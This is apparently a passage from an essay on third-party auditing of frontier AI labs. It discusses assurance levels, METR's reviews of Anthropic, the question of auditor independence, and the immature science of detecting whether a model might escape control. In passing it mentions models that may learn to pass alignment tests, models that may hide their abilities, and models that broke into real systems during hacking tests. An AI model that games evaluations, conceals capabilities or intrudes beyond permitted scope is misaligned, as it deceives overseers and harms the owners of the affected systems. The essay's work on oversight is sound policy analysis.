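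In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues propose something similar for AI. They define an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, along with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor would have deep, secure access to non-public information. They describe four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. They suggest the lowest level as a starting point for frontier AI and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

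Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI belong near the bottom of this scale. METR's work inside Anthropic goes deeper, but no arrangement agreed in 2026 was designed to catch a company determined to deceive. Catching one would require, for example, a way to confirm that the logs the auditor sees are complete, not just that they look normal.

Graded levels would let a buyer require a specific level in a contract, and a legislature could require a higher level as models become more dangerous. But a level describes how much confidence to place in the auditor's findings, not how safe the model is. An audit at the highest level could conclude with great confidence that a model is dangerous. If developers publish the level on their websites without the findings, it will mean as little as "audited" did in token sales.

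Transluce will use a simpler tool in its final report, documenting its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The documentation doesn't grade the assessment, but a reader could use it to answer most of the six questions without searching through announcements.

### Whether anyone can do the job yet

Gyges argues that METR cannot meaningfully check Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

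METR's published work partly answers the concern about capture. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and again in October, and in November it suggested that the company might have missed its own warning threshold. A captured reviewer would probably have been less critical. But friends who disagree about evidence may still hesitate to accuse each other of lying, and the reviews don't show what METR would do if it suspected a lie. The concern about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can ask them to leave. Only a law could give METR a bank examiner's authority, and the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies, is still a draft.

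Qualified evaluators are also scarce. METR is now assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, so anything this one nonprofit misses could affect what the public knows about two of the leading developers. Its staff will struggle to keep up if models and safeguards change every few weeks. But an ordinary auditor can establish when a training run stopped, who approved its restart, and whether a required report existed on the day of release. Leaving those questions to accountants and lawyers would free the few specialists to judge whether a model can hide its abilities. That judgement will require more than access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well, according to EconoTimes.

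A deeper objection is that nobody knows how to do the specialists' part properly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies more than the science can yet support. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Developers report results on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Companies also rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. On this view, a confident verdict from an outside expert could mislead the public more than no verdict would, as high ratings misled some token buyers.

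Cotra is probably right about the largest claims, such as that the risk of losing control of a model is low. METR could offer only a best guess in its October review, which is consistent with this. The objection applies much less to checking whether a developer followed its process, because reading a dated approval doesn't require the science of misalignment. It is also a reason to prefer publishing evidence to publishing verdicts, because if experts disagree about what a test shows, other researchers need to see the test. Redactions like those in METR's November study slow that down. A workable compromise would be to give the full evidence to a second, unconnected group of experts under the same duty of secrecy, and to publish whether they reached the same conclusion.

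Outside scrutiny can also help before the verifier forms an opinion. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic says the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.
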